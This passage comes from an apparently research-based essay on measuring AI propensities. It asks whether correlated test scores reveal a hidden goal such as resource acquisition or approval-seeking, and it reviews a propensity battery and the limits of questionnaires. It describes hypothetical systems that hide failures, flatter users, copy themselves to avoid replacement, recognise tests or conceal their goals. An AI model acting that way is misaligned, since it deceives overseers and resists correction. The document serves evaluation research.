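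The positive manifold is also a poor guide. Under resource acquisition, tests of different kinds correlate at 0.19 on average. Under approval-seeking, the average is −0.06, because the goal makes systems both flatter users and obey supervisors. A laboratory that looked for positive correlations would conclude there was no common factor, even though approval-seeking affects seven of the nine tests.

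The sign of a factor is also arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every loading leaves the correlations unchanged. If there were no goal and systems differed only in how thoroughly their developers trained them to behave well, the loadings would all be about +0.5. With the signs reversed, they would all be about −0.5, which is almost exactly the resource-acquisition column. Only honesty 1 clearly separates the two explanations, because thorough training should make a system more willing to criticize a bad plan, while a goal of acquiring resources gives it no reason to care either way. A general factor with similar loadings on every test, which is what most people would hope to find, is therefore the weakest evidence for any particular goal.

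Petrova and Burden's component fits neither column well. Corrigibility and resistance to sycophancy both load positively on it, but an approval-seeking goal would give them opposite signs. Self-preservation barely loads on it.

The most informative tests reverse the payoff, because this changes the sign of a goal's loading but not a fixed trait's. In honesty 2, a system that admits a failure loses part of its budget. The laboratory could write a second version in which the same admission brings a larger budget, because the failure shows that the system needs more computing power. A resource-seeking system should be unusually candid in this version, so the loading should change from −0.5 to about +0.5. An approval-seeking system should still hide the failure, and so should one that is dishonest by habit.

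### What the tests have to contain

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the largest set of ready-made material for such tests. Its 8,376 questions cover 28 propensities (tendencies, as opposed to abilities) in five clusters: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Several propensities are close to the two hypotheses, including need for power, need for affiliation and Machiavellianism. Each question describes a situation and an objective and offers three options. One serves the objective, one expresses the propensity, and one is wrong for some other reason. In an example from the scoring guide for cooperativeness, a drone has orders to lift a beam with five others, and can either synchronize with them or try to lift it alone.

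A language model wrote the questions so that each would respond to a single propensity. This design is useful for measuring need for power by itself, which would give the laboratory a reference group for a bifactor-(S−1) model. It is much less useful for deciding between goals, because that requires a test that sets one goal against another. The questions may also respond to more than one propensity. A second language model checked the questions for each propensity against that propensity's scoring guide, and agreed with the intended range to within one level for 83 percent of them, but nobody checked whether the questions about power also respond to, say, need for achievement. Unexpected answer habits can also affect scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that scores on a simple deduction benchmark depended partly on a tendency to name particular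 animals as frightening.

Romero and colleagues make no claim about how the propensities are organized and haven't yet used the battery to measure any system. Its five clusters are enough to test for a general factor, although the survival cluster contains only two propensities, one fewer than a bifactor model needs.

A more serious problem is that the battery asks systems to choose between described actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are unlikely to represent what the same language model does as an agent, when software connects it to tools and lets it act over many steps. They give four reasons:

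- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the relevant facts. In one of their examples, it tells the system that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself. An agent in the same situation would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a file browser and one cheerful email about an update, and nobody would ask it anything.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire offers a few fixed answers, while an agent builds its conduct from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
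- **Interaction.** An agent gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it.
- **Processing.** The agent's software adds memory and prompts for planning.

They cite studies in which systems refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents, though they concede that the evidence is preliminary. Contreras's results suggest a similar mismatch even without agents. The questionnaire was reliable, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor, but across five traits the systems' answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the systems' responses. The systems' ranking by answers to direct statements was also unrelated to their ranking by choices in short scenarios. A laboratory could therefore find a strong, replicable general factor in answers like these and learn almost nothing about how the systems behave.

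Tests for a goal should therefore give agents real opportunities to lie, keep an account or take computing power, in an environment where this causes no harm. Researchers should offer each opportunity with more than one set of agent software, since a factor that appears with only one set may come from the software. The tests also need the paired formats described above, because an agent can recognize that it is being tested.

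Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend checking an assessment on systems that researchers have deliberately trained to have the propensity it is meant to measure. If the assessment can't identify those systems, it doesn't measure the propensity. The laboratory could train some systems to seek approval and others to acquire resources, each at several strengths, and run the nine tests on both sets. The resulting loadings would replace the guesses in the table. If they were the same for both sets, the battery could not distinguish the two goals. These systems don't conceal their goals, however, so passing this check wouldn't show that the tests can detect a system that does.

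### Using the factor without claiming a goal

Much of a general factor's practical value doesn't depend on what causes the factor. Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators could run a few well-chosen tests as proxies for the full battery, and that a system's general score might predict behavior that nobody has tested yet. Both uses need only stable correlations. A company could also compare each new version's score with the previous version's and investigate any large drop, without assuming that the drop has a single cause.

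This works under every explanation considered so far, including the direct effects of behaviors on one another that Kan and colleagues simulated.

A system with a good general score can still be dangerous in one respect, so evaluators should report exceptions separately. The correlations may also weaken once developers train on the proxy tests, because scores on those tests can rise without any change in the rest.

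It also doesn't show what to change. If G is a goal, removing that goal should improve all nine scores at once, but if G summarizes separately trained habits, improving honesty would leave the other six scores unchanged. Only experiments that change a system's training can show whether an improvement spreads.
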